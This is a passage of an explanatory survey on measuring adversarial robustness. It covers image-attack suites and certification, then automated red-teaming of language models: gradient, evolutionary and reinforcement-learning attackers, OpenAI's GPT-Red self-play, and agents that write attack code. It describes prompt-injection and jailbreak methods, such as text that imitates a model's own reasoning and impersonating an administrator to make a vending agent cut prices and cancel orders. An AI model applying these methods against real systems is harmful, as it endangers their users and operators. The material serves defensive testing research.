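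*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, by Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), describes another way to save time. Its attack, which has almost the same name as Yao and colleagues' earlier search program, restarts several times from different points. In the first round it records which starting directions led to successes, and later rounds favour those directions. Before each restart it also drops the images furthest from a misclassification, beginning with 10% of them and ending with 97%, and spends the remaining steps on the others. Dropping an image can't make the defence look weaker than it is, because the image is still counted as one the attack failed on.

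On nearly 50 defences, this attack reduced accuracy about 0.1 points further than AutoAttack did, while running the network roughly a tenth as many times. On several defences that were far less robust than their designers had reported, it cut the number of runs by only a factor of less than 3. The attack is adaptive only in a limited sense, because it adjusts its starting points and effort to the network but keeps the same loss and never alters the defence to get around an obstacle.

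Pan and colleagues' own attack temporarily lets pixels change by more than the limit allows. When the limit is 8/255, the attack first allows changes of up to 12/255 for ten steps, then restores the limit. It repeats this cycle with a smaller extra allowance each time. Going outside the limit is meant to help the search, which may otherwise get stuck. At every step, the program clips a copy of the picture to the 8/255 limit and tests that copy, so the adversarial inputs it reports are all within the limit.

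This attack did better than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 networks from RobustBench. On average, it used 38 times fewer forward passes and computed 16 times fewer gradients. If computing a gradient takes twice as long as a forward pass, the 115 hours for the leading CIFAR-10 entry would drop to a little over three. The attack lowered that entry's accuracy from 73.71% to 73.59%. Without the temporary loosening, the figure returned to 73.71%, so the loosening explains the attack's greater strength on this network, and most of the saving in computation must come from other parts of the design.

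On networks with adversarial training, several suites with different designs usually agree to within a few tenths of a point. This is good evidence that the leaderboard figures for such networks are nearly right, but it isn't conclusive, because all these suites rely mainly on gradients and could share a weakness.

A tester who relies on one automated attack can miss vulnerabilities even after running it many times. Pan and colleagues reran AutoAttack with 100 different random seeds on 18 images where it had failed and their own attack had succeeded. AutoAttack failed every time on 10 of the 18.

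### Proofs of robustness

A proof removes this doubt, because it covers every permitted change, including those that no attack has tried. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the classifier's answer is right and a proof shows that no permitted change alters it. It is a lower bound, so

$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}$$

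When the proven lower bound is close to the upper bound found by attacks, robust accuracy is known almost exactly. Croce and Hein give an example with handwritten digits, where the attacker may change each pixel by up to 30% of its full range. One network is proven robust on 93.32% of the test images and keeps 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its true robust accuracy therefore lies within a range of 0.64 points, and no future attack can bring it below 93.32%. Its designers had trained it to be easy to certify, and it was also the most robust of the digit classifiers under attack.

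In the simplest proofs, a program starts with a range for each pixel and calculates a range for each value in the first layer, then the second, and so on to the final scores. If the lowest score in the correct class's range is still above the highest score in every other class's range, no change within the pixel ranges can make the network misclassify the image.

The ranges are often much too wide. Suppose two values in a layer both equal $x$, which can be anything from −1 to 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a program that tracks only the ranges calculates a result between −2 and 2, because it doesn't record that the two values are equal. Such errors build up from layer to layer, so a proof can fail even when the network is safe. Croce and colleagues warn that lower bounds are often far below the true value, especially for networks not trained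 with certification in mind. RobustBench measures only upper bounds for this reason.

### Exact verification

An exact method has no such slack. In a network with the usual activation function, which sets negative values to zero, each unit is either on or off. Once a program fixes which units are on, the whole network is a linear function, and the program can quickly check whether any permitted change that produces this pattern causes an error. It must repeat the check for every pattern that a permitted change could produce.

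If each of $k$ units could be either on or off, there are up to $2^k$ patterns. For 50 units that is about $10^{15}$, and a computer that checked a million patterns a second would need 36 years. Networks for photographs can have many thousands of such units. Practical programs combine the two approaches. They calculate ranges first, and if the ranges are too wide, they split the problem on one undecided unit and recalculate the ranges for each half. They discard a branch as soon as its ranges prove it safe, so they may not have to check most of the patterns. The problem is NP-hard, so every known method will take too long on some networks.

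Researchers compare such programs in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, which began in 2020. The organisers set a network, a property to check and a time limit. A program can prove the property, give an input that violates it, or run out of time. If it runs out of time, the tester learns nothing about the image, whereas a failed attack is at least some evidence of robustness.

### Randomised smoothing

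Randomised smoothing uses only the network's outputs, so it works for large networks. It builds a new classifier from the original network. To classify a picture, the new classifier adds random noise to many copies, runs the original network on each copy, and returns the most common label. The noise in each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

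Let $p_A$ be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the most common label, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed answer can't change as long as the attacker moves the picture by less than

$$R=\frac{s}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is about −1.28. With $s=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is $0.25\times2.56$, or about 0.64. This is a straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

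The proof works because moving a picture slightly moves its cloud of noisy copies by the same amount, so the clouds before and after the move mostly overlap. The old network could have any shape, so the proof uses the worst case, in which a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move separates the leading label from the others. A move of length $r$ then lowers the leading label's probability to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/s)$ and raises the runner-up's to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+r/s)$. In the example, a move of 0.3 changes the probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to about 0.75 and 0.25. They become equal at $r=R$, and for any other network the attacker must move at least that far to make them equal.

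Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so the tester estimates it by sampling. If the network gives all $n$ noisy copies the same label, the tester can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least $0.001^{1/n}$, since a smaller value would produce that result less than once in a thousand tests. No sample can give a better result, so this bound sets the largest radius that the tester can certify with $n$ copies. For $s=0.5$ and $p_B$ at its highest possible value, $1-p_A$, the limits are as follows.

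| Noisy copies per image | Lowest plausible $p_A$ | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Each tenfold increase in computation brings a smaller gain. With 100,000 copies per image, certifying 10,000 images requires a billion runs of the network. AutoAttack needs about 58 million runs and 14 million gradient computations on the leading CIFAR-10 entry. At 99.9% confidence per image, up to ten of the 10,000 certificates could be wrong on average.

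More noise gives a larger radius for the same probabilities, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognise, so the network's accuracy and $p_A$ tend to fall. The smoothed classifier is also slower in everyday use because it has to label many copies of each picture. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the original network may be as fragile as before.

A straight-line radius is hard to compare directly with the 8/255 rule, which limits the change to each value separately. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so changing each by 8/255 moves the picture by $\sqrt{3072}\times8/255$, or about 1.74. A radius of 0.64 is too small to cover that rule, since it covers changes of only up to $0.64/\sqrt{3072}$ per value, or just under 3/255. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius covers less than half of one step on the 0–255 scale. In 2020 Croce and Hein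 judged that certified defences, including smoothing, could not yet compete with adversarial training on data such as CIFAR-10 when the permitted changes are large.

### Why proofs rarely cover language models

A proof of robustness needs an exact statement of what the attacker may do and what counts as failure. Researchers can write down both in one line for images, but not for jailbreaks, because the attacker may write anything and no formula defines a harmful answer. A proof could use a second model to judge the answers, but it would then show only that the judge's verdict stays the same.

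Scale is another obstacle. Exact methods already struggle with image classifiers, and large language models have billions of parameters. They also run once for every token they write, each time on text that includes their own earlier output. Smoothing works better on large models, but it relies on noise that leaves the content recognisable. Replacing a few random words in a request may change its meaning, whereas slight noise in a photograph of a cat doesn't hide the cat.

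Certificates exist for narrow threats. Suppose a filter recognises a certain harmful request, and the attacker can disguise it only by adding up to 20 tokens at the end. A method called erase-and-check runs the filter on the full prompt, then again with the last token removed, the last two removed, and so on up to 20. One of these 21 versions is the original request, so the filter is certain to catch it. False alarms become more common, because a harmless prompt must pass 21 checks instead of one.

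If the attacker can insert the 20 tokens anywhere in a prompt that ends up 100 tokens long, the number of versions to check rises to about $5\times10^{20}$. The certificate doesn't apply if the attacker can reword the whole request, because removing tokens then no longer recovers the original. The most successful searches against Gemini reworded their planted instructions in this way.

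## Automated attackers for language models

No proof of robustness covers an attacker who can reword a whole request, so developers of language models have to search for attacks that work. An automated attacker runs this search without a human tester. It proposes an attack, gets the target model's response and tries again.

### The four-step loop

Nasr and colleagues describe most attacks on language models as versions of one loop:

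1. Propose: write one or more candidate attacks.
2. Score: run them on the target and rate the results.
3. Select: keep the most promising candidates.
4. Update: use the results to change how the next candidates come about, then start again.

In a harmless example of the loop, a tester controls one paragraph of a web page about baking bread and wants an assistant's summary of the page to include the word "lighthouse". The program proposes three versions of the paragraph. One orders the assistant to use the word, another mentions a lighthouse in passing, and the third tells a story about a lighthouse keeper who invented the recipe. A second model scores the results from 1 to 10. The order gets a 1, because the assistant ignored it and warned the user. The passing mention gets a 2. The story gets a 5, because the summary says that the recipe has an unusual history, though it leaves out the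 lighthouse. The program keeps the story, its score and the assistant's output. In the next round it proposes versions in which the lighthouse matters more to the recipe, and one of them gets the word into the summary.

A person typing into a chat window also follows the loop, and Nasr and colleagues count their human contestants as one form of it. They argue that a defence that fails against any adaptive form of the loop isn't robust. The automated forms differ mainly in how they produce candidates and where they store what they learn.

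### Gradient search over tokens

A language model turns each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. With white-box access, a program can calculate the gradient $g$ of a loss with respect to the embedding $e$ of one token in the attack. Here the attacker wants a low loss, because the loss measures how unlikely the model is to give the desired answer. The program can estimate the loss after swapping that token for another with embedding $e'$:

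$$L(e')\approx L(e)+g\cdot(e'-e)$$

A single gradient estimates the effect of swapping in each token in the vocabulary, so proposing swaps takes little compute. At each step, GCG runs the model on hundreds of proposed swaps and keeps the best one. It needs 256,000 queries to find a 20-token suffix.

The attack needs so many runs because its estimate of the loss is accurate only for small moves, and the other tokens may be far away. Suppose an embedding is a single number $z$, the current token is at 0, the only alternative is at 1, and the loss is $2+(z-0.2)^2$. At 0 the loss is 2.04 and the slope is −0.4, so the estimated loss at 1 is 1.64. The true loss there is 2.64, so the swap makes the attack worse. An attack on an image could take a small step to 0.2, where the loss is lowest, but an attack on text can't because there is no token at 0.2.

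Gradient search sometimes works. Nasr and colleagues used it against only one of the 12 defences they tested, the jailbreak defence RPO, and it succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning. But when it fails, the tester can't easily tell whether the target is robust or the gradient estimates were bad.

### Evolutionary search

Other automated attackers avoid this problem by having a language model write the candidates as ordinary text. Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for this in their search against most of the prompt injection defences. At each step, the model gets the goal, a selection of earlier attempts, their scores and a description of how the target reacted, and writes eight new candidates. The search ends after 800 queries to the target.

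Nasr and colleagues had a separate critic model grade each attempt from 1 to 10, because a check for success alone would give nearly every early attempt the same zero. They say this would essentially turn the search into random guessing.

A score that shows partial progress can reduce the number of tries an attacker needs. Suppose an attack works only if the attacker gets three choices right, each with ten options. There are 1,000 combinations, so an attacker who learns only whether the whole attack worked needs about 500 tries on average. If the score also shows how many choices are right, the attacker can change one choice at a time and needs at most 28 tries: one to start, and up to nine more for each choice. A real critic's grades are much less exact, and a bad critic could send the search in the wrong direction.

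To avoid filling its records with copies of one good attack, the program sorts candidates into a grid by length and by how much they differ from the others, and keeps only the best candidate in each cell. A long attack can therefore survive even if a short one scores higher. The researchers also tried a simpler version with a single pool of candidates. The grid did better in a few settings, but they doubt that the choice of algorithm matters much.

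Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defence, the search succeeded on every task tested, after a median of 13 queries. Against GPT-5 Mini, it succeeded on 75% of tasks, and those successes took a median of 58 queries. A standard saved attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini.

Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so raising the limit above 800 queries would probably add little. Running several separate searches per task might add more, because results varied a lot between runs and the researchers ran only one per task. They expect that these extra searches would bring the success rate against GPT-5 Mini close to the rate against the other models.

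### Reinforcement learning

Evolutionary search leaves the attacking model unchanged and keeps everything it discovers in the stored texts, and a search against a new target normally starts from scratch. Reinforcement learning changes the weights of the model that writes the attacks, so that attacks that earned a high reward become more likely.

Nasr and colleagues started with a model that had no safety training, since such a model won't refuse to write attacks. They also gave it the methods section of the paper that introduced each defence. In one session, the attacker writes an attack, gets the target's output and a score, and revises the attack, for five rounds in all. The session's reward is its best score. The researchers ran 32 sessions for each attack task, or 160 attempts, and used a method called GRPO to update the weights. GRPO compares each session's reward $r_i$ with the others:

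$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation. Suppose four sessions have rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 9. The average is 3 and the standard deviation is about 3.5, so $A_i$ is about −0.6 for the first three sessions and 1.7 for the last. The update makes the attacker's text from the last session more likely and its text from the other three less likely.

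If all the sessions earn the same reward, every $r_i-\bar r$ is zero and the attacker learns nothing. A pass-or-fail reward therefore provides no training signal if every early attempt against a target fails. Nasr and colleagues used graded rewards here too, based largely on the probability that the target's model assigned to the answer the attacker was trying to elicit. The attacker did badly at first against Data Sentinel, the defence with a secret key. It then found a few attacks that partly worked, and its score rose suddenly as it refined them.

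OpenAI gives several reasons for using reinforcement learning to train the attacker for its Atlas browser. The harmful tasks can take the browser agent tens or even hundreds of steps, and only at the end is it clear whether the attack has succeeded. Reinforcement learning can handle such delayed rewards. The attacker also improves when OpenAI has a better language model to start from.

Training an attacker costs more upfront than running a single search, but the tester can then use it on many systems. That suits a company that has to test every release.

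### Why attackers repeat themselves

An attacker that learns only from success tends to settle on one tactic. Suppose tactic A works 60% of the time and tactic B works 40% of the time. If the attacker uses A for a share $p$ of its attempts and B for the rest, its success rate is

$$0.6p+0.4(1-p)=0.4+0.2p$$

This is highest when $p=1$, so training pushes the attacker towards using A every time. The tester then finds out nothing about B, even though B also works often and may need a different fix.

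One remedy is to add a reward for variety. Suppose an attempt also earns a bonus of $\lambda$ times the share of past attempts that used a different tactic. On average, A now earns $0.6+\lambda(1-p)$ and B earns $0.4+\lambda p$. The two are equal when

$$p=0.5+\frac{0.1}{\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, the attacker uses A for 70% of its attempts and B for 30%. If $\lambda$ is 0.2 or less, the bonus is too small to matter and the attacker still uses only A. If $\lambda$ is 2, the bonus for variety is so large that the attacker would spend about 17% of its attempts on a tactic C that never works.

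In November 2024, OpenAI wrote that automated red-teaming methods often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. The company had developed a method that separates choosing a goal from searching for an attack. A version of GPT-4 first lists many specific things the target shouldn't do. A second model then learns to make the target do each of them. Its reward has three parts: a score from OpenAI's moderation models, a rule-based score for the goal, and a bonus for differing from past attempts. Because the rule-based score is tied to the goal, the attacker can't get the full reward by making the target break some easier rule.

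MIT CSAIL describes a similar technique, from MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, that trains an attacker to be "curious" by rewarding new prompts that draw toxic responses. Any reward for novelty depends on how the program measures the difference between prompts. If it compares only wording, the attacker can earn the reward by paraphrasing one tactic many times.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red is an attacker that OpenAI uses internally and keeps separate from its products. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) call its training the largest documented safety training run for a language model. They started from GPT-5.5, then the company's best model, and used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. They say their work is close to self-play projects from 2023 and 2025, and differs mainly in its scale and the range of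 tasks.

In self-play, the attacker and the models it attacks train at the same time. One round goes as follows:

1. The program picks a task, such as researching a topic on the web, and a defender model to carry it out.
2. It picks the place where GPT-Red may write, such as one search result, and a goal, such as getting the defender to send out private data.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version.
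4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules of the scenario. A rejected attack earns nothing.
5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its task from that point.
6. Both sides get their rewards, and reinforcement learning updates the attacker and the defender.

GPT-Red receives a reward if its attack is valid and achieves the goal. The defender receives one if it ignores the planted instruction and completes the user's task. If the defender ignores the attack but abandons the task, neither side receives a reward. This keeps the defender from learning to refuse everything.

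GPT-Red's rules are meant to match what a real attacker could do. It may change a single tool response or a few unprotected files, but not the user's own settings. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text where it may write. It can query the defender a limited number of times and sometimes, like the Atlas attacker, sees the defender's full reasoning and actions.

OpenAI built most of the scenarios from tasks it already used to train its models in ordinary skills, so it can turn each new skill it trains into a new setting for practising attacks. The scenarios include browsing, email and calendars, software development, and tools that a customer might connect. In some, GPT-Red has to hide its instruction in an image, using an image generator.

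There are also jailbreak scenarios, in which a judge scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. GPT-Red tries to raise this score, and the defender tries to lower it. A filter removes attacks where the prompt already contains the forbidden material and the task is only something like translating it, since the user would learn nothing new from the answer.

GPT-Red can write and run code, so it can test many variants of an attack at once. Wallace and colleagues tested how much feedback helps an untrained attacker. With the same number of queries, the attacker succeeded more often when it saw each result before writing the next attack than when it wrote separate attacks without seeing any results. This advantage grew with the number of queries.

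In early experiments with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as the calculation with tactics A and B would suggest. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses reduced this problem. The researchers trained one attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's weaknesses. Training against several defenders can therefore produce varied attacks without an explicit bonus for variety.

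During self-play, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a new approach and fell when the defender learned to resist it. Attackers from late in training were nearly always better than early ones at breaking every version of the defender. An attacker trained against a fixed defender became good at breaking that defender but did worse against other defenders.

One attack that emerged late in training imitates the defender's private reasoning, so the defender treats the attacker's text as its own earlier conclusion. Wallace and colleagues had not seen this attack before, although another research team discovered it independently. In MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), Dylan Hunn, who helped create GPT-Red, calls it "extremely persistent about drilling down into an attack that it has discovered".

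Two tests suggest that the training produced a general skill. The first used ten tasks that GPT-Red had not trained on, each aimed at getting a coding agent to leak data. GPT-5.5 without this training did about as well on the easy tasks but stalled on the harder ones, where GPT-Red kept finding attacks. In the second test, GPT-Red attacked a vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then attacked the real machine by posing as an administrator. It got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red also succeeded more often than people had in scenarios from a public contest.

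### Success rates across releases

OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026. It had used weaker versions of the attacker for earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues, or GPT-5.3 according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026).

GPT-Red's success rate fell with each new model release. OpenAI reports that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeed against one version, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a direct injection, the attacker writes to the model in the chat and tries to override the developer's instructions, for example to get it to reveal a secret PIN. The 0.05% figure does not cover instructions hidden in emails or web pages, which OpenAI calls indirect injections.

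OpenAI ran GPT-Red on an internal copy of the contest's scenarios. GPT-Red could test its attacks on each model before submitting them, and the models had none of the other safeguards that a product would have. Its success rate against GPT-5.6 was just under 4%. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* gives a figure of about 3.8%, probably for the same result.

The Decoder points out that a sizable number of attacks would still succeed over hundreds or thousands of attempts. If every attempt had an independent 3.8% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a $1-0.962^{100}$, or about 98%, chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.05% per attempt, the chance would be about 5%. Real attempts aren't independent, because some scenarios are easier to attack than others. If all the successes come from a few weak scenarios, most users are safer than this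 calculation suggests, but users in those scenarios are in much more danger.

OpenAI also ran other tests of GPT-5.6. The table shows how different the results look depending on the attacks.

| Test | Source of the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections in new scenarios | GPT-Red | 0.05% of attempts succeed |
| Indirect injections in the contest's scenarios | GPT-Red | Under 4% of attempts succeed |
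| Strongest attacks, new sets of tasks, and coding | Automated attackers | Model resists between just over 50% and 89% |
| Attacks that imitate the model's reasoning | An earlier trained attacker | Model resists 95.9% (GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2%) |
| Saved attacks from the contest | People | Model resists all of them |

The table's third row looks much worse than the first two, but the results can be consistent. For one of the tests in that row, OpenAI ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and tested it on the stronger half. A model can resist nearly all of an attacker's attempts and still fail against many of the best ones. Wallace and colleagues also say that scoring errors sometimes make a perfect result impossible on their tests.

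A model can also lower an attacker's success rate by becoming less useful. OpenAI says it checked for this and found that GPT-5.6 kept its general abilities and did not refuse legitimate requests more often.

These results are weaker evidence about jailbreaks, image-based attacks and multi-turn attacks, because GPT-Red had less training on them. In its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an A100, a graphics processor from 2020, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. One processor would take about 80 years to do this. At an assumed price of $1.50 an hour, the search cost about $1 million, which would buy about 17,500 hours of expert time at $60 an hour. Automated testing is no longer cheap at this scale, although a company can run thousands of processors at once and couldn't hire that many experts for a week.

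### Training against the test attacker

GPT-Red produced attacks for GPT-5.6's training and was also used to test the model for the first two results in the table. As with the Atlas browser, those low success rates may mean that the model has become robust, or only that it has learned to resist GPT-Red.

Suppose an attacker uses tactic A in 98 of every 100 attempts and tactic B in the other two, and that each works half the time. The developer trains the model on this attacker's output, and the model learns to resist A completely but does not learn to resist B. This attacker's success rate falls from 50% to 1%. A different attacker who uses only B would still succeed half the time, so a developer who relied on the 1% figure would overestimate the model's robustness.

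An attacker that gets feedback, as GPT-Red does, would try tactic B more often once tactic A stopped working. Its success rate would then be a better guide to the target model's real weaknesses. But it can only switch to tactics it can generate, and the target's training may already have covered most of those.

When Google trained Gemini against email attacks, the protection carried over only partly to calendar attacks. Nasr and colleagues draw a similar lesson from image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection against new ones. Searching for new attacks throughout training helped, but only against the kinds of attack the search covered.

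As a precaution, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on scenarios excluded from its training, including the whole area of coding with access to files and tools. These tests show whether the model's resistance carries over to new situations, but not whether it carries over to a new attacker, because an attacker can use the same tactics in every scenario.

The comparison between releases has another weakness. GPT-Red trained against OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5 but finished training before GPT-5.6 did, so some of the drop between those two models may come from GPT-Red not having trained against the newer one. The experiment with a fixed defender shows that such training can matter, since the attacker did best against the model it had trained on.

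People wrote the contest attacks, so they do come from a separate source. But the attacks were saved from before GPT-5.6 existed, and nobody had adapted them to it. A perfect score against them is therefore weak evidence, just as the old attacks on Gemini 2.0 were a poor test of Gemini 2.5.

A stronger test would train a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6 and keep its attacks out of the model's training. Ideally another organisation would build the attacker from a different language model, so that it would be less likely to share GPT-Red's blind spots. All the success rates for GPT-5.6 given here come from OpenAI. But an outside attacker as strong as GPT-Red might need a similar amount of computing, which few organisations besides the largest AI companies can afford.

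## AI agents that design the attack

The automated attackers described so far produce inputs by following procedures that people designed. GPT-Red writes an email or a web page, and GCG finds a string of tokens. An expert who tests an image defence designs the attack procedure itself, as Tramèr and colleagues did for each of the thirteen defences they tested.

Since 2025, researchers have tried to use AI agents to design attacks. An agent reads the code of a defence, or a library of earlier attacks, and writes a new attack program. It can write any code, whereas Yao and colleagues' search could only combine a fixed set of building blocks.

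### Testing agents on published defences

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether agents can break published image defences. They filtered more than 600,000 papers down to 211 distinct defences with public code, but couldn't get most of them to work after a few hours of effort, usually because the code relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. This left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defences from a Google self-study course, which teaches the same ideas with code written to be easy to analyse.

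The agent gets the defence's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how far it may change each pixel, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10. It must return an altered version of each image. A program then runs the defence on the altered images and counts how many it labels correctly, so nobody has to review the attack. The agent has broken the defence if accuracy is less than half of what it was on the original images.

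This rule makes a perfect score on the benchmark unlikely, because some of the 51 defences are probably too robust to count as broken. On TRADES, a well-known form of adversarial training, the best agent reduced accuracy from 85.4% to 57.2%, which counts as a failure for the agent. But the most robust network in Croce and Hein's 2020 tests kept 59.53% accuracy under their full suite of attacks, so an expert might fail here too.

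Carlini and colleagues first simply asked three language models to write an attack. None of them broke a single defence, even with eight attempts at each. Letting them run their code and fix errors for up to 30 rounds raised this to three defences at most. The researchers then built an agent that follows the steps a human expert would take:

1. Turn the defence into a function that takes a picture and returns a probability for each class.
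2. Make that function differentiable, replacing any step that blocks the gradient.
3. Run the one-step attack to check that the gradient points in a useful direction.
4. Extend it to projected gradient descent.

This plan helped a great deal, so people still supplied an important part of the method. The first two rows of the table come from the original March 2025 paper, and the other two come from the version that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues published in July 2025. All the models named are Anthropic's.

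| Agent | Teaching defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The 13% figure is slightly uncertain because the March paper gives the count as 6 of 51 in one place and 9 of 51 in another, but the gap between the two columns is large either way.

### Why real code is harder

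Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results at each step show where the gap comes from. It completed the first step for 31 of the 51 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. Half of its 40 failures came at the first step, before it tried to attack anything. Many defences process the picture with complicated code that is hard to rewrite as a single function. The agents also struggled with the 16 defences that used the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. They kept calling functions that this version doesn't have, and no model broke any of the 16. Without those defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score would be 11 of 35, or 31%.

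Other failures came from not understanding the defence. In one case, the agent replaced a step that blocked the gradient with an invented gradient that only summed the pixel values. The code then ran, but the gradient contained no information about how to fool the classifier. The agents that failed at the last step never found the right remedy for defences whose gradients point the wrong way, such as k-winners-take-all.

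The benchmark includes six of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, so agents can be roughly compared with experts. In the March tests, agents broke two of the six. One was k-winners-take-all, where the best agent cut accuracy from 85.0% to 2.0%. (If this was the version without adversarial training, it was an easy target, since the designers' own attacks had already cut its accuracy to 13.1%.) The other four withstood every agent. They include the defence whose chain of logarithms made its gradient unstable. The experts had cut its accuracy to under 5%, while the best agent left it at 62.9%.

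Tramèr and colleagues had published their attacks on all six in 2020, so the models may have seen the solutions in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this affected the scores much. When they gave the agent the paper describing the published attack, its success rate didn't significantly improve, since knowing which attack works is little help if the agent can't get the code to run.

The attempts cost between \$0.51 and \$3.74 per defence, depending on the model. A human tester paid \$60 an hour would earn that in about half a minute to four minutes. Even at a 13% success rate, it could make sense to run such an agent before hiring human testers.

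All of these scores are more than a year old, and there seem to be no published ones for 2026 models. In March 2026, the newest model listed on the project's page of attack logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The best score for a single agent on real code rose from 21% to 30% between the two versions of the paper, so current agents would probably do better than 37%, though how much better is unknown.

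### Claudini

*Claudini* (first posted in March 2026 and since revised) gave newer agents a narrower job and a better starting point. The agent writes a program that, like GCG, searches for a short string of tokens that makes a language model produce a chosen output. The agent's score depends on how well the program does.

The score is a loss, averaged over the $T$ tokens $t_1,\dots,t_T$ of the chosen output:

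$$L(x)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(t_i\mid x,\,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Here $x$ is the attack string and $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the chosen output. A loss of 2.12 corresponds to a probability of about 12% per token, and a loss of 0.12 to about 89%.

The agent starts with code for 33 earlier attack methods, published between 2019 and 2026, and their results. It then repeats a loop:

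1. Read the existing methods and how well they did.
2. Propose a new method and write it as a program.
3. Run the program on the training targets.
4. Study the result, note what to try next, and start again.

Every method got the same computing budget, so a program couldn't outperform the others just by running longer. For most of the work, the budget was $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations per attack. Running a model with 7 billion parameters on 25 tokens takes about $2\times 7\times10^9\times25=3.5\times10^{11}$ operations, so the budget covers at most about 286,000 runs, slightly more than GCG uses for one suffix.

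In the main test, the attack had to make a model output ten random tokens. Random tokens have no meaning to exploit, so a method can only do well by searching better. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, ran 100 experiments. The researchers compared it with Optuna, a standard program for tuning settings, which got 100 trials on each of the 25 best earlier methods. The agent beat Optuna's best result by its sixth experiment and eventually reached a loss about ten times lower.

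A method can score well on its training targets by fitting their peculiarities. This happened with Optuna, whose training loss kept falling while its loss on new targets stopped improving. The researchers therefore tested every method on targets the agent had never seen, and on two models it had never worked with. The table compares the agent's best-known method with whichever earlier method did best on each model, tuned or not. Lower numbers are better.

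| Model | Used by the agent? | Best earlier method | Agent's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Yes | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | Yes | 3.05 | 4.49 |
| Gemma-7B | Yes | 2.44 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B | No | 0.27 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3-8B | No | 2.01 | 0.77 |

The agent's method has the best average of any single method, at 1.85 against 2.51 for the best of the tuned earlier methods (lower is better). But an earlier method beat it on two of the five models, including Llama-2-7B, on which the agent had spent 44 of its 100 experiments. Testers should therefore keep running the earlier methods too.

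The researchers then tried the methods on a real defence, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions planted in untrusted text. The attack had to make the model answer with one fixed word instead of doing what the user asked. On 50 new instructions, the agents' best methods succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best tuned earlier method. The agents had never worked on this model or on prompt injection. *Claudini* also reports that methods an agent developed against an open-weight safety classifier from OpenAI outperformed all earlier methods on new requests.

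Nasr and colleagues had already succeeded 96% of the time against this defence with attacks in ordinary language, and they had the harder goal of making an agent misuse its tools rather than print one word. The 100% may also overstate what an outside attacker could do, because the researchers fed the attack to the model as token numbers, and some of the strings would turn into different tokens if somebody typed them as text.

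### Where the improvement came from

To find out how much the agents depended on earlier human work, the researchers repeated the search with only GCG as a starting point, though the agents could still use the internet. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a best loss of 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the figures were 6.03 and 1.06. Opus found one of the missing methods online and used it, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings.

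Without the library, Opus reached 2.12, which is better than the 3.78 of the strongest earlier method at its original settings but worse than the 1.70 Optuna reached by tuning that method. The large improvement came from combining an agent with the library, a well-organised collection of other people's ideas.

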